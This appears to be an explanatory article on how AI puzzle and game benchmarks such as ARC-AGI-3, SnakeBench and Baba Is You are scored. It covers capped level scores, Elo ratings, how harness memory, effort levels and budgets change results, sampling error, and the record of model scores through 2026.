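The game score is also capped at the total weight of the completed levels divided by the total weight of all levels, which here is (1 + 2 + 3) / 15, or 40%. If the model had played its three levels much faster than the baseline, the average would have been (1 + 2 + 3) × 1.15 / 15, or 46%, and the cap would have reduced it to 40%. *Witness* (2026), a newer suite of puzzle games that uses the same rule, explains that speed on one level can make up for slowness on another, but never for a level the player did not solve. In the five-level game, a model that earns 1.15 on each of the first four levels can use up to 19% more actions than the baseline on the last one and still score 100%.

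The maximum score for a single level is 115%, which a model reaches by using about 7% fewer actions than the human baseline. The text of the foundation's paper gives this figure, but the paper's formula limits the ratio to 1.15 and then squares it, which would allow 132%. The current testing policy does not mention a level cap, but ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* sets the maximum level score at 1.15. *VISTA* (2026), which used the official scoring program, also applies the limit after squaring.

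### A rule that changed after three weeks

At launch, the suite's scoring formula used the second-best human player as the baseline for each level and capped each level's score at 100%. ARC Prize switched to the current formula, which uses the median player and a 115% cap, on 14 April, 20 days after the release, according to its *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026).

The foundation had two reasons. First, on at least one level, an early choice made without enough information could rule out the shortest solution, so one lucky human could set a baseline that good play would not reach. Second, a player who easily beat the baseline on every level but one still scored below 100%. The foundation estimates the net effect at about half a percentage point for both people and AI.

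That is small for a person, but it was as large as the best AI scores at the time. *Workspace Optimization* (2026) quotes launch results of 0.37% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.25% for Claude Opus 4.6. The foundation's paper of 20 April lists Gemini at 0.40% and Claude at 0.50%, which reverses their ranking. The new rule is the most likely cause of the difference.

On the same day, the foundation replaced 15 of the 25 public games with new versions. *Workspace Optimization* treats two earlier agents' results as not comparable with its own, partly because they came from older versions. A new version can also have a different human baseline, and squaring the ratio magnifies the difference. If the baseline for a level rose by 10%, an agent that used as many actions as before would score 21% higher on that level (1.1² = 1.21), unless the score reached the limit. Anyone who compares results on the public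 games from before and after mid-April needs to rescore the older ones and may need to rerun them.

### What the score hides

The forum user momom2 objects in the post *momom2's shortform* that the formula penalizes play below the human baseline without good reason and comes close to a yes-or-no test of whether a model matches people. The foundation says it squares the ratio because a plain ratio would still give 50% to a model that used twice as many actions as a person, which it considers too generous for such inefficient play.

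Even so, the objection is reasonable for low scores. In a game with six levels, a model that finishes all of them with three times as many actions as the human baseline scores 11%. A model that matches the baseline on the first two levels and fails the rest scores 3/21, or 14%. The second model scores higher even though only the first worked out the whole game. Reporting the number of completed levels next to the score would distinguish them.

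To limit costs, the foundation also stops a model in official tests once it has used five times the human median number of actions on a level. The lowest possible score for a completed level is therefore (1/5)², or 4%. The paper gives the example of a model that takes 100 actions where a person takes 10 and earns 1%, but in an official test that run would end after 50 actions with a score of zero.

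The 115% limit on level scores also hides how far an agent beats the human baseline. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) reports a run in which an agent completed 143 of the 183 public levels and scored 59.4%. It matched or beat the baseline on 66% of the completed levels and reached the limit on 62%. Only about 4% fell in between, so the agent was usually either clearly faster than people or slower than them, which supports momom2's description. ARC Prize saw a similar pattern in frontier models and reports that GPT-6 Astra, in September 2026, used fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels. It used 52% fewer on average, but 7% fewer would have earned the same score under this rule. *VISTA* therefore reports total actions as well.

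The human side of the ratio is also uncertain because it comes from so few people. Only those who completed a level count toward its baseline. According to the published numbers, two of the 12 people who tried sp80 completed its sixth and last level, so the baseline for that level is the slower player's result. That level accounts for 6/21 (29%) of the game score.

Momom2 estimated from the paper's graphs that an average person would score 40% to 80% under the same formula. The published data allow a partial check on five of the public games, which had exactly ten attempts each, because the foundation lists how far each player got. Applying the cap for completed levels to all 50 attempts gives an average of 67%, which is the most these players could have scored. Their true average must be lower unless nearly all of them played efficiently. A model that scores 60% on those games might therefore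 be about as good as a typical tester, even though the scale makes it look 40 points short of human performance.

Other suites score games differently. *Witness* publishes one score for the first five levels of each game and another for all twenty, so a reader can tell a good start from full mastery. AI GameStore, another suite of video games, reports a model's points as a percentage of the median human player's. This resembles the Atari method without the correction for random play.

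### Models playing each other

A suite maker can also have models compete against each other instead of using levels and human baselines. ARC Prize tried this in early 2025 with SnakeBench, in which 50 language models played 2,800 head-to-head games of Snake on a 10 by 10 board. In every round, each model received the board as text, the positions of the snakes and apples, the rules and its own reasoning from the previous move. Both models then chose a direction at the same time. Eating an apple earned a point and made the snake longer, and a snake lost if it hit a wall or another snake's body.

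Kaggle, Google's platform for data science competitions, opened a larger project of this kind, Game Arena, with Google DeepMind in August 2025. It began with a chess exhibition between eight language models, in which OpenAI's o3 beat xAI's Grok 4 in the final. Game Arena added poker and the party game Werewolf in February 2026.

Having models play each other is useful because the games get harder as the models improve. A fixed set of levels can't measure further improvement once a model has solved them all, but a better model can always play a better opponent. Weak players can make the results less informative, though, because beating an opponent that blunders or can't make legal moves is little evidence of strategy. In SnakeBench, most models lost track of their own position and crashed, so blunders decided many games. In the Kaggle exhibition, Kimi K2 forfeited all four games of its match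 against o3 because it could not produce a legal move within the allowed attempts.

Results between pairs of models still have to become a ranking. The usual method is the Elo rating, which the physicist Arpad Elo developed for chess. If players A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, the expected score of A is

E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

where a win counts as 1, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0. SnakeBench rated OpenAI's o3-mini at 1825 and the same company's o1-mini at 1672. A gap of 153 points gives o3-mini an expected score of 0.71 against o1-mini. Equal ratings give 0.5, and a gap of 400 points gives 0.91.

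After each game, the ratings move by K × (actual score − expected score), where K sets the size of the steps. With K at 32, a common choice, o3-mini would gain 9 points for beating o1-mini and lose 23 for losing to it, because an upset moves the ratings more than an expected result does. Over many games, the ratings settle near values that predict the results well.

Ratings based on few games can be quite rough. SnakeBench's 50 models form 1,225 pairs, and it had little more than two games per pair. Llama 3 70B finished 9 rating points above o1-mini, although it won 57% of its games, compared with 62% for o1-mini, and ate about half as many apples per game. Different opponents or luck could explain that. A 9-point gap predicts a score of only 51% to 49%, so their order means very little.

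### Why an Elo rating is not a fixed yardstick

The formula uses only the difference between two ratings, so adding 500 points to every player's rating would leave all the predictions the same. The level of the ratings therefore depends on a convention, such as starting every new player at 1500, and on who else is in the pool.

For example, suppose model A scores 76% against model B, which corresponds to a gap of 200 points. If they are the only two models in a pool with an average rating of 1500, A is rated 1600 and B is rated 1400. If a stronger model, C, that scores 76% against A then replaces B in a new pool with the same average, A's rating falls to 1400. A plays exactly as it did before, and its rating drops only because its opponent changed.

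Keeping B in the pool helps only partly. If all three models are rated together with an average of 1500, B is rated 1300, A 1500 and C 1700. The gaps between the models are correct, but A's rating has still dropped from 1600 to 1500. A chart of the top rating over several years has the same problem, since it mixes the progress of the best model with changes in the rest of the pool. For the same reason, a rating of 1825 in SnakeBench can't be compared with 1825 in human chess.

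Even the gaps between ratings can be misleading. Model A may beat B, B may beat C, and C may beat A, because each has a style that works against one opponent but not the other. No set of three ratings can predict all of those results, so the ranking depends partly on how often each pair plays.

The best remedy is to fix the rating of an opponent that never changes. In chess, this could be one version of an engine with fixed settings, which a tester could run again in ten years. An old language model is less suitable because its developer may withdraw it. Tracking models over years requires several fixed opponents of different strengths, so that each new model has at least one that it neither beats nor loses to almost every time. With a single opponent, the estimate becomes unstable once a model wins nearly every game. By the formula, a model that scores 98% is 676 points stronger than the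 opponent and one that scores 99% is 798 points stronger, so one extra win in 100 games moves the estimate by 122 points.

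## How the test set-up changes the score

Even when the opponent or levels stay the same, a model's score also depends on its harness, reasoning effort, tools and memory, and on the number of attempts, time and money the tester allows. GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 is the best-documented example, because ARC Prize published its scores and costs at six effort levels in each of two harnesses. The harnesses differ mainly in what the model remembers between moves.

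### What a model remembers between moves

A language model keeps nothing from one request to the next, so the harness has to resend any earlier moves the model needs with every new request. In a long game, the harness can pass on the record of moves and screens, the short notes in the model's replies, and the reasoning the model wrote before each reply. AI companies usually hide this reasoning from customers, but their software can carry it from one request to the next.

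In July 2026, OpenAI looked into why GPT-5.6 Sol had an official score of only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. The official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action. Sol still had its past moves and brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again on each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. Each screen has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell, the conversation could hold only about 42 screens.

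OpenAI then ran the games with two settings from its own products. One keeps the model's reasoning. The other, called compaction, summarises a conversation that has grown too long instead of cutting off its beginning. On the 25 public games, Sol wrote about a sixth as much text and its score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on these games, so the settings raised Sol from about a quarter of the human average to about four-fifths.

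The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares GPT-5.6 Sol's 38.3% with the official 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. The two scores come from different harnesses and also from different sets of games, because official scores use the semi-private games. OpenAI may still have had a fair complaint, since ARC Prize had reportedly tested OpenAI's model through an older type of interface that lacked features Anthropic's interface already offered. If so, treating both models identically would have favoured Anthropic.

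François Chollet replied that testers may not use harnesses that were built for the suite or contain knowledge of its format, but may use general settings open to every customer. He conceded that using different settings for different companies creates "a potential parity issue", which he would tolerate if testers report the settings and the cost.

### GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses

When GPT-6 Astra came out in September, ARC Prize tested it both ways. In the standard harness, every company's model gets the same minimal interface and keeps only the notes it chooses to write. The other harness, called the Provider Adapter, uses memory features designed by the model's own developer. For Astra, it preserves the hidden reasoning and compacts long conversations. These are the results on the semi-private games:

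| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Adapter score | Standard cost | Adapter cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |

The adapter adds 36 points at maximum effort and 80 points at low effort, so no single figure describes the harness's effect. Changing the reasoning effort moves the score by up to 45 points in the standard harness but by only 3 in the adapter, partly because the adapter's scores are so close to 100% that they have little room to differ.

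Every adapter run cost less than every standard run and scored higher. Surprisingly, maximum effort was the cheapest setting in both harnesses, probably because each action requires another request with a long history attached, so a model that reasons more but wastes fewer actions can cost less overall. Across the public and semi-private games, Astra solved 167 combinations of game and effort level in both harnesses. On those, the adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. ARC Prize also found that the adapter runs were about 3.7 times faster.

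ARC Prize uses the standard harness to compare models under equal conditions. It argues that the harness provides all the information needed to solve each game, and that a future general intelligence should be able to solve the games with it. Under this harness, the score depends partly on how well a model writes notes to itself. Astra's notes were unusually compact, with their own shorthand for object lengths, control positions and the order of planned moves.

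The adapter measures how well a model does with the memory its developer built for it. This is closer to how customers use the model, but it makes the test harder to inspect, because ARC Prize can't read the reasoning that passes from one request to the next.

### Why "none" beat "low"

In the standard harness, Astra scored twice as high with reasoning effort set to "none" as with "low". The harness keeps the model's visible replies but discards its hidden reasoning. A possible explanation, though only a guess, is that Astra does its working in the visible reply at "none" and in hidden reasoning at "low", so the working is lost only at "low".

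The adapter results make the row even odder. A run without hidden reasoning gives the adapter no reasoning to preserve, yet the score rose from 35.2% to 96.7%. Either compaction provides most of the adapter's benefit at this setting, or "none" did not switch reasoning off. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) gives some support to the second possibility. He tried Astra at five levels from low to maximum and noted that it doesn't support "none". ARC Prize may have had a different version or used the label for something else.

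The 96.7% is therefore weak evidence of what Astra can do without written reasoning. GPT-5.2, running without reasoning and with one attempt per puzzle, solved 1 of 300 puzzles on Pencil Puzzle Bench.

### Baba Is You, with and without a time limit

Baba Is You is a commercial puzzle game in which the player changes the rules by pushing words around. While the blocks WALL, IS and STOP are in a row, the player can't walk through walls. If the player pushes one of the blocks out of line, they can.

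In *Baba Is Solved by Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* (July 2026), Migdał and Grabowski tested 15 models on the eight introductory levels. They turned the game into text and gave the models commands to move, undo, restart and view the board. Each model had three attempts per level, of up to 60 minutes each, and all used the same harness, Terminus-2.

GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 succeeded in all 24 attempts. For weaker models, the score depended heavily on how the testers counted attempts. GPT-5.6 Luna succeeded in 63% of its attempts but solved 88% of the levels at least once in three tries.

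The time limit also affected the scores. Migdał and Grabowski first set it at 10 minutes, which badly skewed the results, and even at 60 minutes many correct solutions arrived barely in time. A limit in minutes also makes the score depend on the speed of the company's servers. The harness caused part of the delay. Like the official ARC-AGI-3 harness, Terminus-2 discarded the models' reasoning between turns, so they kept solving the puzzle from scratch. Three models still got perfect scores, which suggests that on easy items a poor harness may waste time and money without lowering the score.

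For the next stage, the Lake, the testers effectively removed the time limit, set reasoning effort to high, allowed one attempt per level and changed the harnesses. Claude models ran in Anthropic's Claude Code, GPT models in OpenAI's Codex, and Gemini models in a repaired Terminus-2. Fable 5 and Sol solved every level except Sunken Temple, a bonus level. Because these conditions all changed at once, the results can't show how much the lost reasoning had lowered the earlier scores.

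In August, Migdał tested newer models on both stages. Migdał, in *Gemini 3.7 Flash, Grok 4.6, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro*, lists 15 Lake levels, although the July article counts 14. These are some of the results, including two from July:

| Model | Harness | Solved, of 15 | Total time | Total cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5 | Claude Code | 14 | 2h 36m | $53.25 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Codex | 14 | 9h 16m | $31.42 |
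| Gemini 3.7 Flash | Terminus-2 | 14 | 9h 11m | $55.76 |
| Grok 4.6 | Terminus-2 | 13 | 20h 16m | $46.20 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 | Claude Code | 13 | 22h 7m | $8.48 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | Terminus-2 | 6 | 7h 46m | $269.48 |

The first three models solved the same number of levels, but Fable 5 took less than a third as long as the other two. Some kind of time limit also seems to have returned, because nine failed attempts in the full results ended within a minute of the four-hour mark. These include Grok 4.6's only two failures.

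A company's own harness is not always the best one for its model. Migdał got slightly worse results running Grok in xAI's harness, and much worse results running DeepSeek's model in DeepSeek's harness. Choosing the better harness for each model is reasonable, but a tester who tries several and keeps the best score gives some models extra chances at a high score.

The human comparison also depends on the test procedure. Migdał and Grabowski timed a streamer who played the Lake on the game's release day. He was about 4 times as fast as Fable 5 and 13 times as fast as Sol, and he solved Sunken Temple. But he played the levels in order and could learn from each one, while the models were run on each level in isolation.

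### Samples, tools and budgets

Testers can also let a model produce many solutions to the same item. In an early example, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on 100 semi-private tasks from the first ARC-AGI suite with 6 samples per task, and 87.5% with 1,024, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). The second run used 172 times as much compute.

Tools can change the task. ARC Prize turns off code execution and web search by default, and it blocks web search partly because searches could leak semi-private items. It ran Astra separately with PRO-LONG, a harness that lets a model write and run programs. For tu93, the public game with the maze, guards and patrols, Astra wrote one program to find a path, another for combat and a third to predict the patrols. The human testers had neither a code interpreter nor a scratch pad, so their results are not a fair baseline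 for such a run.

An agent system can combine many such aids. NVIDIA (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 100% on the public games inside its AVO system. The model's baseline score was 30%, but it was measured under different test conditions, so the 70-point difference does not isolate the effect of AVO. Tuning a harness to known games can raise scores even further above what a model would get on new ones.

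Budgets are also part of the set-up, and testers don't always keep to them. ARC Prize's policy caps a semi-private run at $10,000, but all 12 Astra runs in the table cost more, from $17,332 to $49,791, so a strictly enforced cap would have stopped every run early.

### Sampling error and repeated runs

Even if every condition stays the same, a score is an estimate from a limited number of items. Count each solved item as 1 and each unsolved item as 0. If a model can solve a proportion p of all puzzles of this kind, the result on one randomly chosen puzzle has a variance of p(1 − p). The average over n independent puzzles has a variance of p(1 − p)/n, so its standard error is

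SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

About 95% of such scores fall within 1.96 standard errors of the true proportion. In practice, the tester has to use the observed score for p.

| Score | Items | Standard error | 95% margin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 56% | 300 | 2.9 points | ±6 points |
| 56% | 84 | 5.4 points | ±11 points |
| 37% | 30 | 8.8 points | ±17 points |

The last two rows match GPT-5.2's results with repeated checking on Pencil Puzzle Bench. A score of 37% on 30 puzzles is compatible with a true rate from about 20% to 54%. Halving the margin takes four times as many puzzles. The margins are approximate because the formula assumes a random sample, and benchmark makers usually pick items for variety or difficulty.

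ARC-AGI-3 scores each game from 0 to 1 instead of pass or fail, so the formula gives an upper limit on the standard error. With 55 games, Astra's 62.7% has a margin of up to 13 points. The 3-point difference between maximum and extra-high effort could easily be chance, but the gaps between the harnesses are far too large for that. The 18-point gap between "none" and "low" is about twice its largest likely standard error, so chance is an unlikely but possible explanation.

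A model can get different results on the same puzzle in different runs because its output is partly random. This variation is separate from the variation between sets of puzzles. A model that solves the same 168 of 300 puzzles every time scores 56% on every run, but its score on a fresh set of 300 puzzles could still differ by several points. If a model instead has a 56% chance of solving each puzzle, its score varies between runs with a standard deviation of 2.9 points. Real models fall somewhere between these two cases.

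Rerunning the test averages out the variation between runs, but only adding puzzles can reduce the uncertainty about how a model would do on other puzzles. The 24 attempts in the Baba Is You introduction, for example, cover only eight levels. Qwen3.8 27B succeeded in 5 of the 24 attempts and the older Qwen3.6 27B in 7, a difference Migdał sensibly treats as noise.

Comparisons between two models can be more precise than their separate margins of error suggest, because both models attempt the same items. If model A solves 47 of 84 puzzles and model B solves 41, the gap of 7 percentage points is smaller than the margin of error on either score. But if A solved every puzzle that B solved, plus six more, then all six puzzles on which they differ favor A. Between equally good models, a split that one-sided would happen about 3% of the time. Testers need to publish results for each item, not just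 the totals, so that readers can make this comparison.

ARC Prize bases each score on a single run because repeated runs are expensive. The 12 Astra runs cost about $358,000 in total, and running each one three times would have cost more than $1 million.

### A frozen procedure or a current one

Researchers who track models for years must decide whether to freeze the test procedure. A frozen harness tests old and new models the same way, but developers keep training models to work with newer software. For example, OpenAI trains its models to retain their reasoning throughout a conversation, so a harness that discards this reasoning removes something the models have learned to rely on and may understate how good they have become.

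Updating the harness along with the products avoids that problem, but then the trend mixes better models with better harnesses. The results from December 2026 show how much the choice matters. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports these ARC-AGI-3 scores:

| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | Not reported |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
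| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The two models with adapter scores are 20 points apart in the standard harness but almost level with the adapter. From GPT-6 Astra in September to GPT-6.2 Astra in December, OpenAI's best score rose by 7.6 points in the standard harness and by 0.1 with the adapter. The standard harness scores suggest continuing progress, although the rise is within the sampling margin, while the adapter scores are too close to the maximum to show any.

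The simplest remedy is to report both series, as ARC Prize now does with clear labels. Readers can then use the standard series to compare models under constant conditions and the adapter series to see what current products achieve.

When a harness changes, the tester can rerun older models in the new one. GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% is 92 points above GPT-5.6 Sol's official score. If the model change is counted first, the model accounts for 55 of those points and the harness for 37. If the harness change is counted first, the split depends on what Sol would score in the adapter. If that score were about 38%, as in OpenAI's own test on the public games, the harness would account for 30 points and the model for 62. The tester could measure Sol's score in the adapter instead of assuming it, but only while OpenAI still offers the model.

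### Cost as a second axis

A tester can also plot the score against the cost. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* does this, with cost per task on one axis and a line joining each model's effort levels. These lines typically flatten as the model spends more time reasoning. A run is a poor choice if another scores at least as high for less money, and the remaining runs form the cost frontier. Of the 12 Astra runs, only the adapter runs at maximum and high effort are on the frontier. The more expensive of the two scores 1.3 points higher and costs $1,485 more.

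Models with equal scores can differ in cost. In September, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (2026) gave both GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 53 on its index, which combines several suites. Astra cost $3.26 per task and Fable 5.1 cost $7.63.

Price per token is a poor substitute for the cost of the whole task. On the Lake, GLM-5.2's tokens cost about a quarter as much as GPT-5.6 Sol's. But GLM-5.2 used so many more tokens that its run cost $37.51 and solved 11 levels, while Sol's cost $31.42 and solved 14. ARC Prize calculates costs from retail prices, which can change even when a model does not, so a long series should record token counts as well as dollars.

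How the cost of an AI run compares with a person's depends on which costs are counted. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $12.78 per attempted game before bonuses. With the $5 bonus and the 42% completion rate on the public games, that comes to about $35 per finished game. Astra's 99.9% run cost about $342 per game, roughly ten times as much. But most of the human fee pays for a person's time. ARC Prize estimates that the energy the brain uses per attempt would cost 0.067 cents as electricity.

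## The record of ARC-AGI and other suites across model releases

François Chollet published the first ARC-AGI suite in 2019, and the series now includes three suites over seven years. On each suite, scores stayed low for a while and then rose steeply.

### An ARC-AGI grid task

Each item in the first two suites starts with a few pairs of coloured grids. In every pair, the same hidden rule turns the input grid into the output grid. The test taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new input. This toy example uses numbers for colours, with 0 for black:

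```
          Input      Output

Pair 1    0 0 0      0 0 0
          3 0 0      3 3 3
          0 0 0      0 0 0

Pair 2    0 0 0      0 0 0
          0 0 0      0 0 0
          0 7 0      7 7 7

Test      0 2 0      ?
          0 0 0
          0 0 4
```

The first pair fits at least two rules: a coloured cell might fill its whole row, or it might only spread to the right. In the second pair the 7 also spreads to the left, so the rule must be that a coloured cell fills its whole row. The answer is a row of 2s, a row of 0s and a row of 4s.

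ARC-AGI grids have up to 30 rows, 30 columns and ten colours, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026). The median item has three example pairs. The test taker gets two attempts at each test grid, and an attempt counts only if every cell is right. Every item has its own rule, which is meant to make practice on other items useless. Two people who tried the private items of ARC-AGI-1 scored 97% and 98%.

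### Contest entries

Contest results need a separate record from those of general models. Contestants build programs specially for these puzzles and ARC Prize runs them under strict compute limits, while a general model is a product that companies sell for all kinds of work. These are the winning scores in the main contests, all on private items:

| Contest | Suite | Winning score |
| --- | --- | --- |
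| 2020 | ARC-AGI-1 | About 20% |
| 2024 | ARC-AGI-1 | 53.5% |
| 2025 | ARC-AGI-2 | 24.03% |
| 2026 | ARC-AGI-2 | 91.25% |
| 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | 72.56% |

The 2020 winner searched through combinations of handwritten operations until one turned every example input into its output. Most ARC-AGI-1 programs worked this way for the next three years, according to the foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3*. An ARC Prize newsletter from June 2024 listed the record as 39%, so the best score had risen about 19 points in four years.

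The 2024 winner used test-time training, in which the program trains its neural network a little further on a puzzle's example pairs before answering it. NVIDIA's team won in 2025 with the same technique, using a fairly small language model and many computer-generated practice puzzles, at a cost of about $0.20 per puzzle. The winning score fell from 53.5% in 2024 to 24.03% in 2025 because the newer suite, ARC-AGI-2, is harder. People take about ten times as long to solve one of its puzzles as one from the earlier suite.

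Very simple systems can solve a small share of the puzzles in ARC-AGI-1. CompressARC, which won a paper award in 2025, trains a new network of only 76,000 parameters on each puzzle, using no other puzzles. It solved 20% of an ARC-AGI-1 evaluation set, taking about 20 minutes per puzzle on one graphics card.

Faisal reports that four teams passed 85%, the threshold for the grand prize, on ARC-AGI-2 in the 2026 contest. Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 contest. It had also won the 2025 preview with 12.58%, but the preview used only three hidden games, so its two scores are not comparable.

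### General models

ARC Prize published its results for OpenAI's o3, an early reasoning model, on 20 December 2024. The table covers general models from that point on. Most of the recent scores come from ARC Prize's *Results*, a running list of models. Faisal reports the last two standard-harness scores.

| Date | Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3, standard harness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
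| December 2024 | o3 | 75.7% to 87.5% | – | – |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | – | 37.6% | – |
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | – | – | 0.5% |
| About 1 June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 92.5% | 72.1% | 1.5% |
| 9 June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 98.5% | 89.2% | – |
| 9 July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.8% |
| 24 July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 97.5% | 90.4% | 30.2% |
| 2 September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 98.5% | 95.0% | 62.7% |
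| 9 November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 98.5% | 93.8% | 81.2% |
| 17 November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 98.5% | 95.8% | 70.3% |

The list groups each OpenAI release as a family, so for GPT models the ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 columns show the family's best score.

On ARC-AGI-2, the best score by a general model rose from 37.6% to 92.5% in seven months, then by only 3.3 points in the next four. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 barely changed at first. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, published on 1 May, reported 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7, no better than the launch scores. The record then rose from 7.8% to 62.7% in 55 days.

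Test conditions may have affected some of these scores. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* mentions a change to the test prompt, which may have contributed to the rise from 0.5% to 1.5%. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) says the testers had time to run that model only at high effort, so its score of 30.2% may understate its ability.

Opus 5 also completed five public games that no model had finished before. That brought the total to six of 25, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, so earlier models had together finished only one.

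Since September, several more models have come close to or reached the maximum. ARC Prize lists GPT-6.1 Sol at 96.37%, Gemini 4 Argon at 97.46%, Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and GPT-6.2 at 100%. The list doesn't include the harness used, but it seems to show each model's best result. The figures for Argon and GPT-6.2 match their scores in the Provider Adapter harness, which keeps a model's reasoning between moves, and Fable 5.2's figure is far above its 81.2% in the standard harness.

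Scores on ARC-AGI-3 did not rise for every developer's models at once, and other new models are still near zero. Meta's Muse Spark Open scored 0.42% in October, Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 2.82%, and Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 2.55% in November.

### How sudden the ARC-AGI-3 rise was

A percentage scale hides progress near 0% and 100%. xAI's Grok models scored 0.32% in July, 2.11% in August and 10.05% in September. On a chart from 0 to 100, the first increase is almost invisible and the second looks like a sudden jump, although the first was proportionally larger (6.6-fold versus 4.8-fold).

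Odds give a fairer view of the whole range. A score s corresponds to odds of s / (1 − s), so 50% is 1 to 1 and 80% is 4 to 1. The records in the standard harness then look like this:

| Model | Score | Odds | Growth since the previous record |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | 0.005 | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | 0.015 | 3.0 times |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 0.084 | 5.5 times |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | 0.43 | 5.1 times |
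| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 1.7 | 3.9 times |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 4.3 | 2.6 times |

The step to GPT-6 Astra is more than 30 times as large as the step to Opus 4.8 in percentage points, but about the same size in odds. Odds have no direct meaning here because an ARC-AGI-3 score measures efficiency, not probability, but they correct for the way percentage scores compress differences near 0% and 100%.

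Some of the acceleration in June and July remains. The odds grew about 28-fold in the eight weeks from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5, compared with only threefold in the ten weeks before that.

### Small errors on long tasks

All-or-nothing scoring also affects the shape of the curve, most of all on long tasks. If mistakes are independent and a single one ruins the task, a model that gets each step right with probability p finishes a 50-step task with probability p⁵⁰. The table compares this with a five-step task:

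| Success rate per step | Five-step task | 50-step task |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 59% | 0.5% |
| 97% | 86% | 22% |
| 99% | 95% | 61% |
| 99.7% | 99% | 86% |

Each row has roughly a third as many errors as the row above, so the underlying progress is steady. That progress looks gradual and levels off on the short task, but on the long task the model seems useless and then, two rows later, succeeds more than half the time.

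If solving an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle is like solving several ARC-AGI-1 puzzles in a row, a model's ARC-AGI-2 score should equal its ARC-AGI-1 score raised to some power. A power of 4.5 works surprisingly well for several models in ARC Prize's list. Reflection's Beam 1.0 scored 74.0% on ARC-AGI-1, which predicts 26% on ARC-AGI-2, and it scored 23.5%. The first Inkling model scored 79.5%, which predicts 36%, and it got 36.5%. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 90.5%, which predicts 64%, and it got 61.3%. The prediction fails for other models, such as Kimi K3, whose 94.5% predicts 78% but which scored only 60.4%. Because of these failures, and because the power was chosen to fit the scores, this evidence supports the idea but doesn't prove it.

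ARC-AGI-3 is less all-or-nothing than a grid puzzle because a model earns credit for each level it finishes. However, it earns nothing for a partly finished level, and later levels require everything from the earlier ones. ARC Prize found a "binary-like pattern" in which frontier models, once they understand a game, generally play it about as efficiently as people. If mistakes in individual key presses were the main problem, weaker models would understand many games but finish them inefficiently. More likely, models fail because they make a mistake somewhere in a chain of inferences about what each control does, which objects matter, what counts as winning, and how the new level changes the rules.

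This account explains why steady progress can look sudden. It doesn't explain where the progress came from.

### Where the progress came from

The best-supported cause of the rise in ARC-AGI-1 scores is the new practice of training models to reason before they answer. Between 2019 and 2024, developers trained language models with far more data and computing power, but the models still did poorly on this suite. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that even in March 2026, the latest models without reasoning did poorly on it. The contest winners used a quite different method, test-time training, which also adapts to each new puzzle while solving it, and both methods sharply raised scores in the same year.

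Reasoning models had been on sale for 18 months when they scored under 1% on ARC-AGI-3, so their arrival can't explain the later rise. Developers may have changed their training again in 2026, but they publish few details. ARC Prize attributes Opus 5's lead to stronger logical reasoning, but that doesn't explain what Anthropic changed. Opus 5 was the first model that the testers saw translate the games into algebra, with equations for reflections.

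Higher spending per puzzle doesn't explain the improvement well either. Opus 4.8 at low effort solved 62.2% of ARC-AGI-2 for $1.68 per puzzle, while Opus 4.5 had solved 37.6% for $2.20. Raising Opus 4.8's effort from low to high, which lets it reason for longer, added another 10 percentage points and cost 63% more.

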